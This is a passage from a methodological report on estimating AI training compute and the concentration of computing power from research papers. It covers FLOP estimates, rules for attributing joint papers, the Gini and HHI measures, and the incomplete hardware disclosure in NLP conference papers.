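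The approximation works less well for some models. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so only those should count. In small models, a large share of the parameters may be in the embedding tables, where looking up a word takes almost no arithmetic. The larger version of the original 2017 transformer has about 213 million parameters, about 62 million of them in these tables. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, based on a layer-by-layer calculation. With the same number of tokens, the simple formula gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, 38% more.

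Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because this avoids guessing the utilization. However, this method is incomplete for monitoring compute because it gives the amount of computation but not which chips performed it or who owned them.

### A typical paper, with details missing

Suppose that the authors of a paper trained a model on eight A100s for three days. Three days are 259,200 seconds. With a peak of 312 TFLOP/s and 40% utilization, the training compute is

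8 × 259,200 s × 312 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The table shows how this estimate changes when a paper omits one detail and the reader has to guess it, or when the chips ran in a slower number format than the reader assumed.

| Missing detail | Value used instead | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to 2.6 × 10²⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization | 30% to 50% | 1.9 × 10²⁰ to 3.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.75 to 1.25 times |
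| Number of chips | 1 | 3.2 × 10¹⁹ | one eighth |
| Running time | 1 to 30 days | 8.6 × 10¹⁹ to 2.6 × 10²¹ | one third to 10 times |
| Number format | TF32, about 156 TFLOP/s | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | one half |
| Number format | FP32 without tensor cores, about 19.5 TFLOP/s | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | one sixteenth |

Authors are least likely to state utilization, but leaving it out causes the smallest error here. Leaving out the number of chips causes a much larger one. Under the rule that Chen and colleagues use for some analyses, the paper would count as having one chip, and both its reported capacity and its training compute would be too low by a factor of eight. One chip is at least a lower bound, whereas the running time has no comparable minimum. Authors who name eight A100s may have used them for 20 minutes to test a finished model or for 30 days to train a new one. The second job takes over 2,000 times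 as long as the first, but the reported capacity is the same.

The number format can matter even more than the number of chips. FP32 is more precise than the 16-bit formats but much slower. TF32, a less precise variant of FP32, lies between them in speed. The table assumes 40% utilization throughout, which probably exaggerates the differences between formats, since chips tend to get closer to their peak speed in slower formats. Chen and colleagues use the 16-bit speed for every paper, but some authors will have trained in FP32, especially in the earlier years. The older Epoch AI guide recommends assuming FP32 when there is no other evidence, but the 16-bit speed for large models from companies, which can afford engineers to optimize their training.

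When a paper gives both the hardware and the size of the model and its data, comparing the two compute estimates can expose errors. Suppose the same paper described a dense model with one billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens. Training it would take about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Eight A100s can perform only 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP in three days, even at 100% utilization, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong. A program could run this check on every paper with enough detail and send the impossible cases to a person for review.

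### Whose computation counts

Two correct compute estimates for the same model can differ if only one includes the training of an existing model it was built on. Epoch AI includes that training and records fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, separately. This works for describing a model but can mislead a monitor that wants to know who used which chips. If a university fine-tunes one of Meta's Llama models on eight A100s, Meta's chips did nearly all of the computation behind the result. Adding up such totals by organisation would credit the university with Meta's compute, and count it again for every other group that fine-tuned the same model. A monitor should therefore count only the computation that each organisation did itself, which is also what a hardware statement usually describes.

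The European Commission requires developers of the largest models to count the computation they used to generate synthetic training data, unless the data are public, but lets them leave out evaluations and failed experiments. Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model takes, in total, 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final training run, based on evidence about the development of GPT-3, OPT-175B and BLOOM and about Meta's computing infrastructure. Academic researchers also repeat experiments and try different settings, so "three days on eight A100s" may describe only one run of many.

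### How often papers give signs of actual use

Chen and colleagues checked whether they could measure compute used instead of reported capacity. They took 240 papers that named GPUs, 15 from each conference and year, and read the extracted passages for any indication of running time or the number of runs or tokens. They found such information for 92 papers (38.3%). Even these papers were hard to compare, because some gave a duration, others gave a number of runs or tokens, and few gave enough to calculate chip-hours without further assumptions.

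The true share may be somewhat higher, because the researchers looked only at passages that mentioned GPUs. A paper that names its chips in one section and gives the training time in another would count among the 148. But a paper needed only one such detail to count among the 92, and the number of runs is of little use without the length of a run. The share of papers that allow a full estimate of training compute must therefore be well below 38%, unless many details appeared outside those passages.

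In the survey by Hao and colleagues, GPT-4o mini found no GPU-hours in 88.6% of the papers whose authors could supply the figure when asked. The model's errors account for part of this, but the equivalent share for GPU type was much lower, at 48.3%.

For most papers, mining yields the hardware's capacity but not the amount of compute used. Chen and colleagues chose not to restrict their study to papers that report running times, because authors who report them may differ systematically from those who don't.

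### Epoch AI's confidence bands

Epoch AI attaches one of three labels to its estimates, and each label stands for a 90% confidence interval. The last column shows each label applied to the example of eight A100s.

| Label | Interval | Typical evidence | Range around 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times lower to 3 times higher | The developer reports the compute or all the details needed, or only utilization is missing | 8.6 × 10¹⁹ to 7.8 × 10²⁰ |
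| Likely | 10 times lower to 10 times higher | Another detail, such as the number format, is unclear | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ to 2.6 × 10²¹ |
| Speculative | 31 times lower to 31 times higher | Important details such as hardware and running time are themselves estimates | 8.3 × 10¹⁸ to 8.0 × 10²¹ |

Missing details can lower an estimate's confidence label. MedBERT's developers reported that they trained the model, which processes medical records, for a week on one V100, but not which number format they used or whether they used tensor cores. That omission alone could change the result by a factor of four, so the estimate falls outside the "Confident" band. The estimate for GPT-4 is "Speculative" because OpenAI did not publish its hardware or training time, and Epoch AI had to rely on second-hand reports.

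The confidence label covers a model's training compute, number of parameters and dataset size, and reflects the least certain of the three. A model with well-documented hardware can therefore have a low confidence label because its dataset size is unknown.

These bands are much wider than the 30% margin within which the European Commission expects developers to estimate their own training compute. Developers have usage logs and know their number formats, while outsiders have to reconstruct both. Wide bands are still good enough for some questions. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The example paper is nearly 40,000 times below this threshold, so even a "Speculative" estimate would be enough to show that it is below it. But such an estimate would be of little use for ranking two labs whose largest training runs differ by a factor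 of two.

### Estimates from benchmark scores

When a developer reveals too little about a model's hardware, size and data, Epoch AI can use the model's benchmark scores as indirect evidence of its training compute. Models trained with more compute generally score higher.

The researchers first collect scores on many benchmarks for models whose training compute is known. For each benchmark, they fit an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, then use it to find the compute that corresponds to the undocumented model's score. Combining many benchmarks makes the estimate less dependent on any one test. To check the method, they leave out some benchmark results and see whether the estimates remain reasonable. They can also take into account what they know about the developer's computing resources.

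The relationship between compute and benchmark score is fairly predictable for models of different sizes in the same family, but looser between developers with different data and training methods. A developer with better methods can reach a given score with less compute, so a curve based on less efficient models would overestimate the compute. For the leading language models of 2024, Epoch AI therefore used only reference models that were about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family or better. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, can cause the same error, because the small model may score much higher than its training compute would suggest. Estimates also become unreliable near the top of a curve, where a large increase in compute raises the score only slightly.

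Compute estimates based on benchmark scores assume a link between compute and performance, so researchers cannot use them as evidence for that link. Epoch AI records the estimation method for each model so that users can filter these estimates out. Anyone studying the distribution of chips should also exclude them, since a benchmark score contains no information about whose chips a developer used or which company made them.

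## From single papers to a measure of concentration

Capacity is reported for individual papers, but measuring concentration requires an estimate of how much computing power each organisation has. Researchers therefore have to decide which organisation to credit with each paper's chips, add up the results by organisation, and choose a formula that summarises the distribution as one number. Each choice can change the answer considerably.

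### Dividing the credit for a joint paper

Hao and colleagues credited each paper to the institution of its senior author, who is usually listed last. If that author had several affiliations, they counted only the first. They credited papers from organisations with many sites, such as Google Research, to the country where the organisation has its headquarters.

Chen and colleagues recorded every organisation in the author list, so a paper by a university and a company counts for both, a method known as full counting. Under fractional counting, the organisations share a single credit. *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (Waltman and van Eck, 2015) describes several versions of this, including equal shares for each organisation and equal shares for each author. A third option is to give all the credit to the first author's organisation.

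Suppose a paper has five authors. The first works at a company, and the other four, including the senior author, work at a university. They report 64 A100s. The university reports a total of 16 A100s in its other papers, and the company reports 80 in its other papers. The table shows how each rule divides the 64 chips and the company's resulting share of the two organisations' combined total.

| Rule | Credit to university | Credit to company | Company's share of combined total |
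|---|---|---|---|
| Senior author's institution | 64 | 0 | 50% |
| Full counting | 64 | 64 | 64% |
| Equal shares per organisation | 32 | 32 | 70% |
| Equal shares per author | 51.2 | 12.8 | 58% |
| First author's institution | 0 | 64 | 90% |

One paper can move the company's share from 50% to 90%. Full counting also counts 64 chips as 128, which raises the combined total from 160 to 224. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) reports that critics often object to full counting because it similarly makes countries' publication counts add up to more than the number of publications in the world. Full counting is reasonable for counting the papers an organisation took part in, but not for adding up chips.

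Waltman and van Eck generally prefer to divide credit by author or by address. They argue that if nine authors come from one organisation and one from another, a split of 0.9 to 0.1 probably reflects the work better than half each. This makes sense for intellectual contributions but much less for hardware, because a single company author may give the whole team access to the company's cluster. If all 64 A100s in the example belonged to the company, dividing them by author would credit it with only a fifth. The first-author rule gives the right answer only because the company's employee is listed first. If the employee were listed second, it would credit every chip to the university.

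Some researchers also work for both a university and a company. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) acknowledges that fractional counting does not fully resolve the similar case of an author with posts in two countries. Waltman and van Eck divide such an author's share equally between the employers, which keeps the totals correct, but the split is not evidence of where the experiments ran.

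A monitor could calculate its results under several rules and publish the range. It could also check the acknowledgements, where authors often thank whoever gave them computing time. Hao and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to search each paper's acknowledgements, but only for funding sources.

### Problems that remain under every rule

If a university group rents eight A100s from Amazon, every rule in the table attributes the chips to the university. This is correct for studying who uses chips but wrong for studying who owns them. Authors don't always mention that they rented their chips, so the dataset will mix owned and rented chips without labeling them.

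Shared clusters cause a related problem. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), a study of how scientists adopt AI models, ran its software on V100s and A100s across 32 nodes (servers) of Lincoln Laboratory's Supercloud. The passage does not give the number of GPUs in each node or how many the team could use at once. When groups from several universities use a shared cluster like this or a national supercomputer, each of their papers may list the same machines. Crediting those machines to each university makes computing power look larger and more evenly spread than it is.

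The same chips can also appear in many papers from one organisation, so adding up the chips reported in each paper can count them repeatedly. A lab that owns one eight-chip server and uses it in 20 papers would have a total of 160 chips, the same as a lab that owns 160 chips and publishes once. Using only the largest configuration that each organisation reports correctly gives 8 and 160 for these labs. However, it would count a university with 30 departments that each own an eight-chip server as having eight chips instead of 240. A monitor could calculate both the sum and the maximum, and treat an organisation's rank as uncertain if it differs between the two.

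Google Research and Google DeepMind appear as separate names in author lists but have the same parent company. Whether to merge them depends on whether the monitor tracks research groups or whoever ultimately controls the chips. Similarly, Waltman and van Eck note that a study may want to treat Leiden University and Leiden University Medical Center as one organisation. Matching all such names can take so long that their own centre's ranking of 750 universities divides credit by address instead.

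Chen and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They write that author affiliations and full counting "cannot identify resource ownership" or access to shared infrastructure, and that readers should treat their comparisons between organisations and countries as descriptive.

### Three measures of concentration

The simplest measure is the share of capacity held by the top 20% of papers. Chen and colleagues rank each year's papers by reported capacity and divide the combined capacity of the top fifth (rounded down to a whole number of papers) by that of all the papers. If every paper had the same capacity, the result would be about 20%. The measure ignores how capacity is distributed within the top fifth, so it can be the same whether one paper reports a very large capacity or a hundred report fairly large ones.

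The Gini coefficient compares every participant with every other. In the form given in *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), a study of a decentralised AI network, it is

G = (sum of the differences |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j) / (2 × n² × mean)

where n is the number of participants and xᵢ is the amount that participant i holds. It is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one of many participants has everything.

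Competition authorities mostly use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The HHI squares each share, which gives large shares much more weight than small ones. As Naldi and Flamini (2014) explain in *The CR4 index and the interval estimation of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, the HHI is 1 for a monopoly and 1/n for n equal firms. Authorities often express shares as percentages, which puts the maximum at 10,000. The US Department of Justice considers a market highly concentrated above 1,800, or 0.18 on the scale from 0 to 1. Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized participants that would produce the same value, so an HHI of 0.25 corresponds to four.

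Suppose that four labs report 40, 30, 20 and 10 units of compute. Their HHI is

0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30

which corresponds to 3.3 equal labs. Their Gini coefficient is 0.25. If the labs with 30 and 20 units turn out to be subsidiaries of the same company, the HHI rises to 0.42. If a researcher adds sixteen labs that have no compute at all, the HHI stays at 0.30, but the Gini coefficient jumps to 0.85. Anyone who calculates a Gini coefficient from publications therefore has to decide whether an organisation that reports no chips counts as zero or stays out of the calculation. Chen and colleagues leave papers without hardware data out, because their authors may well have used chips.

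The measures also give conflicting results on real data. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents, mainly news articles, press releases and company blogs. Its data on chips and computing cover 740 companies. The top 10% hold 85.5% of the relationships and the Gini coefficient is 0.881, which suggests extreme inequality. Yet the HHI is only 0.054, far below the American threshold and equivalent to about 18 equal companies. The Gini coefficient is high because many of the companies have few relationships, while the HHI is low because no single company dominates. Neither figure measures compute, since a contract for ten chips counts as much as one for 100,000. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting companies by revenue would probably show more concentration.

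The choice of participants matters as much as the formula. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports an HHI of about 0.05 for the developers of the frontier models released in 2025. Chinese organisations released 79 of these 164 models and American ones 68, so the HHI by country is at least 0.40. Both figures count every model equally, regardless of its size.

### What the extraction studies found

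Chen and colleagues found that the top fifth of papers with usable data accounted for between 83.9% and 89.9% of reported capacity in each year from 2020 to 2023, but received only 27% to 32% of citations.

The median paper's reported capacity rose from about 91 TFLOP/s in 2020, less than that of a single V100, to 1,248 TFLOP/s in 2025. Part of this fourteenfold increase came from faster chips, since an A100 has 2.5 times the peak speed of a V100. Authors also used more chips. The share of papers with only one or two GPUs fell from 49.5% to 35.9%, although only 11.7% of papers in 2025 had nine or more. The rising median doesn't show that concentration fell, because the largest configurations may have grown just as fast.

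Papers with at least one industry author, including joint papers with universities, reported 84.8% more capacity than other papers from the same year, conference and topic. The coefficients of a fuller statistical model imply that industry papers without academic coauthors had about three times the capacity of papers without industry authors, and joint papers roughly 1.5 to 1.7 times. The categories overlap too much for these figures to be precise, but the order is plausible if companies supply the chips for their collaborations. In that case, full counting would credit universities with much of their partners' hardware.

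The difference is unlikely to be due to company authors naming their chips more often. Chen and colleagues found that papers with and without industry authors did not differ significantly in how often they reported usable hardware details. However, this check covers only published conference papers, not work that companies keep to themselves.

Of papers with a Chinese institution, 30.4% were in the top fifth by capacity for their year, the highest share among the countries compared. The shares for the United States, Canada, Japan and the United Arab Emirates were also above the 20% that an even distribution would give, while those for Israel, Spain and Switzerland were below it. A paper counts for every country in its author list, so an American-Chinese paper that used a large cluster raises both countries' shares, wherever the cluster is.

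Hao and colleagues studied papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT. They credited 4,851 papers to 611 academic institutions and 1,425 to 163 companies, an average of about eight per academic institution and nine per company. A few companies published far more than that, with Google and Microsoft producing more papers than any university.

Hao and colleagues compared institutions' computing resources with the number of papers they produced. Chip counts showed no consistent pattern in either industry or academia. The relationship was clearer when resources were measured in FLOP/s, especially for companies, which also dominated the upper end of the range. Newer chips would explain this, since eight H100s add the same amount to a chip count as eight V100s but have six to eight times the peak speed, depending on the version.

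Another result in the same study seems to contradict this one. When Hao and colleagues compared individual papers, they found both chip counts and FLOP/s evenly distributed between academia and industry, and they reported no strong correlation between computing resources and the type of institution. Both findings could be true if most company papers use ordinary amounts of hardware and a few use far more. The senior-author rule may also hide part of the difference, because it counts a joint paper as academic whenever its senior author works at a university, even if the chips belonged to a company. The estimate by Chen and colleagues is better evidence of a gap, since it controls for year, conference and topic.

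A few extreme values can also distort such comparisons. The accepted papers in the study by Hao and colleagues used a median of four GPUs but a mean of 46, with a standard deviation of 933. About 1,000 papers reported a number, and one with roughly 30,000 GPUs could alone produce a standard deviation that large. Such a value could be a real cluster or an extraction error. Anyone who publishes a concentration figure should first check the few largest records by hand, because they contribute most of the total.

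### Concentration among papers is not concentration among owners

Chen and colleagues found that a fifth of papers accounted for over 80% of capacity, but this doesn't show how capacity is divided among organisations. Ten universities could each own 64 identical chips and publish one paper that uses all 64 and four papers that use two each. The ten large papers would be the top fifth of the 50 papers and account for 640 of the 720 reported chips, or 89%, even though every university owns the same amount of hardware.

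Now suppose that one company wrote all ten large papers and the universities wrote the other 40. The share of the top fifth is still 89%, but a single organisation accounts for all of it. The measure is the same in both cases because it doesn't take into account who wrote each paper. Chen and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could group the papers by organisation and calculate an HHI under each attribution rule. The result would still describe only organisations that publish details of their hardware.

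### How silent labs change the result

Frontier labs rarely disclose their chips, and a lab that reports nothing can change the HHI more than all the others combined. If 900 unreported units existed in addition to those in the earlier example of four labs with 40, 30, 20 and 10 units, they could belong to one lab or to ninety labs with 10 units each.

| Labs included | HHI | Equivalent number of equal labs | Gini coefficient | Largest lab's share |
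|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four reporting labs only | 0.30 | 3.3 | 0.25 | 40% |
| Plus one silent lab with 900 units | 0.81 | 1.2 | 0.72 | 90% |
| Plus ninety silent labs with 10 units each | 0.012 | 83 | 0.06 | 4% |

The published papers are identical in all three rows. They are as consistent with a near-monopoly as with a market of almost equal labs, and no improvement in extraction accuracy would help distinguish the two cases.

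The HHI of the whole population splits into two parts:

HHI = c² × (HHI of reporting labs) + (1 − c)² × (HHI of silent labs)

where c is the share of all compute that belongs to the reporting labs. In the example, c is 0.1, so the reporting labs contribute 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003. The silent labs contribute anything from almost nothing to 0.81. At a c of 0.9 the total would have to lie between 0.243 and 0.253, however the silent labs divided the rest.

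Economists have formulas for estimating concentration when they know only some of the market shares, but these need care here. Naldi and Flamini give upper and lower bounds on the HHI when the shares of the four largest firms are known. Their formula assumes that no unknown firm is bigger than the smallest known one. If that were true of the four reporting labs, the HHI could be no higher than 0.012, the value with ninety silent labs. With one large silent lab, the true value is nearly 70 times that. Akimitsu adds up the squared shares of named participants only, but still counts the others in the market total. This gives a lower bound of 0.003 that is valid whoever owns the remaining compute, but too low to be of much use.

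Both methods also require knowing total compute, which cannot be determined from papers. A monitor could read 99% of all AI papers and still have a c of 0.1 if the organisations with the largest fleets wrote the remaining 1% or published nothing. To narrow the range, the monitor needs outside estimates of total compute and of the largest silent lab's share.

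## What authors leave out of their papers

Frontier labs disclose little about their chips, and many researchers who publish papers don't name theirs or don't say how many they used. Those who give a number have often used more than they report. Most of these omissions make computing power look smaller than it is, but they can also make it appear to grow faster than it did.

### How often authors name their chips

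In the papers that Chen and colleagues studied, the disclosure rate (the share of documents that contain a given hardware detail) rose sharply from 2020 to 2025 and differed between conferences.

| Papers | Identifiable chip model | Chip model and number |
|---|---|---|
| All three conferences, 2020 | about 30% | about 15% |
| All three conferences, 2025 | 57% | about 49% |
| EMNLP, 2020–2025 | 54.8% | 41.6% |
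| ACL, 2020–2025 | 50.2% | 40.0% |
| NAACL, 2020–2025 | 31.1% | 24.6% |
| Main programmes together, 2020–2025 | 49.6% | 38.5% |
| Findings papers, 2020–2025 | 58.7% | 42.2% |

The share of papers with both a chip model and a chip count rose from 15% to 49%, which distorts the total for any single year. Even if the number of papers and the chips used for them had stayed the same, the total of reported chips would have more than tripled.

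Counting a paper as one chip when it gives no chip count also distorts the trend. About half of the papers that named a chip in 2020 gave no count, compared with about one in seven in 2025. This rule lowers the estimates for early years more than for later ones, which makes growth look steeper. Leaving these papers out avoids this problem but makes the sample smaller.

A monitor could estimate the total for all papers at a conference by dividing the reported total by the disclosure rate, which means multiplying the EMNLP figure by 2.4 and the NAACL figure by 4.1. The result is probably too high, because it assumes that authors who don't name their chips use as many as authors who do. Some authors who name no chips used none of their own, and a theoretical paper may not need any. The 2025 figure therefore doesn't mean that 43% of authors concealed their hardware.

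The last row of the table covers a second tier of accepted papers that the conferences publish as Findings. Their authors name chips more often but use fewer, with a median of two GPUs against four in the main programmes. Adding Findings papers raises the number of papers with usable data from 5,360 to 9,546 and lowers the median to three GPUs. Anyone who monitors only the main programmes will therefore underestimate the total and overestimate what a typical group uses.

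### Why another study found much lower rates

Hao and colleagues found far less disclosure in papers on foundation models from 2022 to 2024, but they label their counts inconsistently. They first report that 1,096 papers (16.8%) gave the type of GPU and 1,608 (24.7%) gave its memory. In the next sentence, they report that 16.51% gave the number of GPUs and 24.22% gave the type. Both pairs of percentages come from the same two counts, divided first by 6,517 papers and then by 6,640, the number before the researchers removed duplicates. The second set of labels is more plausible, because authors generally name a chip more often than they say how many they used. If those labels are correct, about a quarter of the papers named a GPU type and about a sixth gave the number of GPUs.

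Part of the difference from Chen and colleagues comes from the extraction. In the accuracy test on 400 papers, GPT-4o mini found 84% of the true chip names and DeepSeek-V3.2 found 95%. Using GPT-4o mini instead of DeepSeek-V3.2 would lower a disclosure rate of 50% to about 44%, which is still far above 24%. But Hao and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini a harder task. Their prompt contained 18 questions about each paper, including the cost of the dataset and the source of funding, and a list of seven Nvidia chips to choose from, which left out the H100 and the RTX A6000. The model seems to have gone beyond the list at times, since their published ranking has ten GPU types, but it may have missed some chips that weren't listed.

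The choice of papers probably matters more. Nearly half of the foundation-model papers (48.7%) were about inference, and many of their authors used closed models such as GPT, which run on someone else's chips. A survey by the same team supports this explanation. GPT-4o mini found the number of GPUs in 40% of the surveyed papers whose authors could supply one, but in only 16.5% of the full collection. If the surveyed authors were typical of GPU users, only about 41% of the full collection would have involved GPUs. The true share is probably higher, because people who volunteer for a survey about their hardware are also likely to disclose more about it in their papers.

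Both collections include ACL, EMNLP and NAACL papers from 2022 to 2024. Comparing their records for the same papers would show how much of the gap comes from the extraction.

### What conferences ask authors to report

Many conferences now ask authors about compute when they submit a paper. The general machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026) requires a checklist and, according to the checklist's guidelines, rejects papers submitted without it. ACL, EMNLP, NAACL and their European sister conference, EACL, share a reviewing system, ACL Rolling Review, which has its own checklist. CVPR, the main computer-vision conference, introduced a separate compute form as a pilot for 2026. The table also draws on Hao and colleagues' comparison of eight conferences, which includes the NeurIPS wording used in 2024.

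| Conference | What the form covers | Experiments left out of the paper |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Type of processor, own cluster or cloud provider, memory, compute per run and in total | Authors should disclose whether the project needed more compute than the paper reports |
| ACL, EMNLP, NAACL, EACL | Model size, total computing budget, infrastructure | Authors should include them |
| ICML | Amount of compute and type of resources | Not mentioned |
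| CVPR (2026 pilot) | GPU and CPU use, training time, efficiency | Authors report the primary experiments and the final model |
| ICLR, COLM | No question, but authors may describe compute in a reproducibility statement | Not mentioned |

These requirements are weaker than they look. ACL Rolling Review lets authors answer "No" to the compute question if they explain why, and says that this is not grounds for rejection. However, it can reject a submission without review if authors give incorrect or misleading checklist answers, or systematically give neither a section reference nor a justification. The question also combines three things, so authors who report their model's size and their university cluster's name might reasonably answer "Yes" without naming a chip.

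Authors must submit the CVPR form, but reviewers never see it. A separate committee reads the answers, which don't affect acceptance. This removes one reason to understate or exaggerate, but it also means most of the data can't be mined from publications. A few forms are public because authors included them in their papers' supplementary material.

ACL Rolling Review, by contrast, publishes the completed checklists of accepted papers, beginning with EMNLP 2025 (ACL Rolling Review, *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, 2025). Authors who answer "No" may put the missing information in the checklist, so a program that reads only the paper can miss a hardware statement there. Software can read the checklists accurately. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, extracted 73,922 answers from 3,214 checklists and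 found only three errors in the 2,911 items they checked by hand.

### Whether a required answer leads to more disclosure

Hao and colleagues report that conferences with a compute question tend to have higher disclosure rates. This is only weak evidence that the question increases disclosure, because the conferences also differ in subject, and researchers in some fields train models more often and have more hardware to describe.

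The timing also doesn't show whether the checklist increased disclosure. NAACL's *Reproducibility Checklist* asked authors about their infrastructure and average running time as early as 2021, and the present checklist followed in 2022. Disclosure rose over the same period, but large models also became more important, and authors may have begun to describe their chips because readers wanted to know. Nor does the checklist explain why NAACL's disclosure rate is about 20 percentage points lower than those of ACL and EMNLP, where authors answer the same questions.

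Jinnath and Zhao found that authors ticked "Yes" more often for questions about reproducibility, including those on computing, than for questions about ethics. But these answers are the authors' own claims, and some of the sections they cited didn't answer the question. Across all questions in the main-programme checklists, 44.9% of the 2,074 justifications for a "No" were empty or no longer than ten words, though the share was lower for questions on experiments. In 50 of the 1,809 main-programme checklists (2.8%), authors said they had run no computational experiments and then answered "Yes" to a question about those experiments.

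At EMNLP 2025, Findings authors ticked "Yes" to the compute question slightly less often than main-programme authors. But in data from Chen and colleagues, which cover three conferences and six years, Findings papers name a chip more often than main-programme papers. A different mix of years could explain this, but the mismatch is a reason not to use the ticks to measure disclosure.

A compulsory question may well encourage some authors to name their chips, but nobody has shown how many. The effect is clearly limited, since authors at these conferences had to answer the question in 2025 and about half of the papers still lacked either an identifiable chip or a number. Jinnath and Zhao have linked the checklist answers to the sections that authors cited. Matching those links with extracted hardware records would show how often authors who answered "Yes" gave a usable statement.

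### What authors said about their own papers

Hao and colleagues surveyed 229 first or co-first authors to find out what papers omit. They recruited the authors between September and December 2024 through university mailing lists and social media, and gave each a $20 gift card. Each author could answer for up to five papers, and the final data cover 312 papers. Every paper had to be about foundation models, finished and publicly available. The researchers discarded 56 responses, for example because the respondent was not a first author or had not finished the paper.

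Respondents gave the number and type of their GPUs, the memory per GPU and the average running time. The table compares their answers with what GPT-4o mini found in the same papers. The last two counts in the third column are calculated from the rates of missing data the study reports.

| Detail | Papers whose authors supplied it | Of these, papers in which GPT-4o mini found it | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
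| Number of GPUs | 288 | 116 | 40% |
| Type of GPU | 292 | 151 | 52% |
| GPU hours | 281 | 32 | 11% |

The table leaves out the study's counts for human readers, which, as noted earlier, seem to be counts of the papers in which GPT-4o mini found nothing. If GPT-4o mini missed a fifth of the statements it should have found, as it did in the test by Chen and colleagues, about half of the papers included the number of GPUs.

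In the comparison described earlier, 65 of the 140 papers reported fewer GPUs than the author had used, 21 reported more and 54 (38.6%) reported the same number. Reasons for the differences included unreported experiments and clusters.

The true agreement may be lower. GPT-4o mini found a GPU count in only 116 papers, and 24 others used no GPUs. These add up to 140, so the comparison may include the 24 papers that had no GPU count to report. If all 24 are among the 54 matches, only 30 of the other 116 papers (26%) stated the right number, and 65 (56%) stated too low a number.

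Some of the disagreement could also come from the survey question, which asked for the "Number of GPUs that I used in this paper" without saying whether this meant the most in use at one time or the total over all experiments. An author who used eight GPUs on one cluster and four on another could answer 8 or 12. Extraction errors and faulty memories would add differences in both directions. But authors who used more GPUs than they reported outnumber those who used fewer by about three to one, and random mistakes would not produce that imbalance.

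When a paper gives a figure for capacity, that figure is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. Hao and colleagues don't report by how much, so their study provides no correction factor. It also reveals little about companies, because only about one in eight of the first authors counted came from industry (36, compared with 267 from academia). These counts add up to more than the 229 people who took part, so they probably refer to papers.

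### Whether companies disclose less than universities

If companies named their chips less often than universities, papers would understate the difference in computing power between them. Chen and colleagues tested this on 13,745 papers, after excluding 167 that named TPUs. They first used a paper's year, conference and topic to predict whether it would name an identifiable chip. They then added information about the organisations involved, such as whether a company took part and the number of institutions, and checked whether the prediction improved.

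Papers with a company author disclosed their hardware at about the same rate as other papers. They were 0.9 percentage points less likely to name a chip (95% confidence interval from 4.5 points less likely to 2.7 points more likely) and 1.0 point more likely to give both a chip and a number (from 2.5 points less likely to 4.5 points more likely). Neither difference is statistically significant, nor are the differences for the other organisational characteristics. Excluding papers that named TPUs may have slightly lowered the measured disclosure rate for companies. This removed authors who disclosed their TPUs but kept those who used them without saying so, and Google, which makes TPUs, is likely to have many of both.

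Year, conference and topic are not good predictors of whether a paper names its chips either. Given one paper that does and one that doesn't, the full model correctly identifies which is which 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of what makes authors name their chips is therefore unknown, and it could be related to how many chips they have.

The test compares how often company and university authors name their chips, so it can miss differences in how much compute goes unreported. If half of 100 company papers and half of 100 university papers named their chips, the test would find no difference, even if the remaining company papers each used 2,000 chips and the remaining university papers each used four. The test also groups Google with small start-ups. It covers only published work, so a company that names its chips in ten conference papers but never describes its largest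 training run looks completely open.

Reviewers may also select for papers that used more hardware. mlhonk (2026), who attended CVPR, reported in the blog post *61. CVPR 2026 Recap* that acceptance correlated strongly with a higher GPU count on the compulsory form. Hao and colleagues found a weaker pattern at ICLR, the only conference they studied that publishes rejected papers. Rejected papers used fewer GPUs on average, but the distributions for accepted and rejected papers were very similar. If the CVPR result is right, accepted papers overstate the hardware of a typical research group. Estimates of total capacity based on them would still be too low, because they omit the chips used for rejected papers.

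### Failed runs

Researchers rarely write about failed experiments. This matters much more for training compute than for reported capacity. If a group trains a model ten times on the same eight A100s and describes only one run, its paper still reports the group's largest configuration correctly but leaves out nine tenths of the computation.

The projects in the survey lasted a median of 123 days. If a group kept its eight A100s busy for a quarter of that time, about 31 days, a paper that describes one three-day run covers only a tenth of the compute used. Cottier and colleagues estimated that large models take 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run. That range may be too low for some academic projects.

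The ACL Rolling Review question is the most useful for filling this gap, because authors answer it with a total over all experiments and can give an estimate. On the CVPR (2026) form, authors who trained several times are instructed to report the final model, so even a complete set of forms would understate the computation used.

Missing runs always lower the measured total, but they don't necessarily change how concentrated it is. If every organisation used three times as much compute as its papers describe, their shares would stay the same. Measured concentration would be too low if the largest organisations ran more unreported experiments for each published one than the smallest did, and too high if they ran fewer. The survey can't show which, because it compares numbers of GPUs and has few respondents from companies.

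### Experiments on other companies' models

Researchers increasingly study models such as GPT or Claude by sending text to the developer over the internet and paying for each request. The models run on chips in the developer's or a cloud company's data centre, and the researchers usually don't know what kind of chips these are.

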